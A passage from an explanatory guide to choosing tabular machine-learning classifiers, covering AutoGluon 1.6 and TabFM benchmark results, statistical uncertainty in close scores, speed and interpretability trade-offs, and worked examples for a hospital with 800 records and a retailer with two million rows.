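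An ensemble of older methods can still lose to one newer model. AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* release notes give these results from a reduced version of TabArena with one split per dataset:

| System | Elo | Improvability (lower is better) | Training (seconds) | Prediction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.6 with TabPFN-3 | 1821 | 5.8% | 159 | 7.0 |
| TabFM, default | 1791 | 5.1% | 613 | 138.4 |
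| AutoGluon 1.6, free for commercial use | 1745 | 6.8% | 137 | 6.2 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | 1638 | 7.9% | 3,758 | 27.4 |

TabFM, which Kong and Das (2026) announced in *Introducing TabFM*, beat all of AutoGluon 1.5 on its own. Adding TabPFN-3 put AutoGluon ahead of TabFM on Elo but not on improvability. This comparison isn't neutral, because Amazon and Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN-3, both support AutoGluon's development. Stronger foundation models have since appeared on TabArena, so a portfolio's age is worth checking.

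An automated system does much of the work of choosing a classifier, but the user still has to specify the right metric and type of split. AutoGluon 1.6 lets users declare that rows belong to groups or follow a time order, and then accounts for that structure in all its internal validation. Without that information, it would select and weight models by their results on the wrong type of split.

### When the scores are too close

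In the example with 200 loans and a spread of 4 points, there is about a 56% chance that B is better by more than a point, a 32% chance that the two are within a point of each other, and a 12% chance that A is better by more than a point. If the lender chooses A, it should expect to make 1.3 fewer correct decisions per 100 than with B. That loss may be acceptable if A is already in service or much cheaper to run. The lender should decide how large a loss it will accept before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to pick a limit that favours the classifier it already likes. The limit should not be too low because, as Hand warns, changes in the population can cancel small gains.

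Training time matters most for models that need frequent retraining, and prediction time matters most for models that must return predictions immediately or score millions of cases. In TabArena, the tuned and ensembled version of TabPFNv2 took about 21 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, more than 250 times as long as default CatBoost.

Interpretability can determine the choice when someone has to explain or check individual predictions. An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each column, plus the effects of some pairs of columns, so a loan officer can see how much a second missed payment raises the predicted risk. With default settings, its average improvability in TabArena was 16%, against 9% for CatBoost and 33% for linear models. It therefore usually performs somewhat worse than CatBoost but much better than a linear model. On a table with three columns, it may perform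 just as well as CatBoost, and the lender can test this in minutes.

Maintenance work is easy to overlook because it comes later. AutoGluon 1.6 can't load models trained with earlier versions, so upgrading means retraining and checking the new model. Licences can also rule out a method. For example, commercial use of TabPFN-3 requires a licence from Prior Labs.

### A hospital with 800 patient records

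A hospital wants to train a model on 800 patient records and use it at a new site. If all the records come from one site, neither a test on those records nor a benchmark can measure how well the model will work at the new site. The hospital would first need some records with known outcomes from another site.

Suppose instead that the records come from eight sites, with 100 patients each. The hospital should train on seven sites, test on the eighth, and repeat this for every site. When it tunes within each round, it should also keep each site's records together.

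TabArena's random splits make it a poor match. Foundation models do well on tables of this size, but grouped data have been a weak point for them, and BeyondArena has too few grouped datasets to show which model does best on them. A sensible short list would be a foundation model, CatBoost, an explainable boosting machine and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The hospital should be able to run the foundation model on its own computers, so that patient records don't have to leave the building.

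Even a fairly large lead may not settle the choice. If the foundation model beat logistic regression by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across the eight sites, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −1 to 7 points, and the prediction interval for the new site from about −10 to 16. With results like these, the hospital has good reason to choose a model that its doctors can inspect. It should then run the model at the new site without acting on its predictions until enough outcomes are known to check them.

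### A retailer with two million rows

A retailer has two million rows of past customer data and wants to predict each night which customers will buy again within a month. It should train classifiers on earlier months and test them on a later one. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of 100,000 test customers, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.1 percentage points. A benchmark average with a spread of 4 points would then get less than 0.1% of the weight when combined with the test result. Benchmarks can therefore help the retailer decide which classifiers to try, but they should have almost no influence on the final choice.

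One month may be unusual, which adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. The retailer should repeat the test with several earlier cut-off dates, as BeyondArena does, and check whether the same classifier performs best each time.

Two million rows is outside TabArena's range and twice BeyondArena's maximum. The closest evidence is from BeyondArena's largest tables, where RealMLP led and foundation models fell behind. LightGBM, CatBoost and RealMLP are therefore good candidates, with logistic regression as a check on whether the complex methods improve results enough to justify the extra work. To save time, the retailer can compare a few configurations of each on 200,000 rows, then train the best two or three on all the rows, rather than only the best one, because the order can change as the data grow.

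The retailer could choose between the finalists by prediction time. At TabArena's median speeds, scoring two million customers would take less than three minutes with default CatBoost, about 16 minutes with a single tuned RealMLP configuration and nearly six hours with a RealMLP ensemble. If the ensemble were 0.1 percentage points more accurate than CatBoost, it would classify 2,000 more customers correctly each night. That might be worth six hours of computing if each correct prediction saved the retailer a dollar, but probably not if the only result were a slightly better mailing list.
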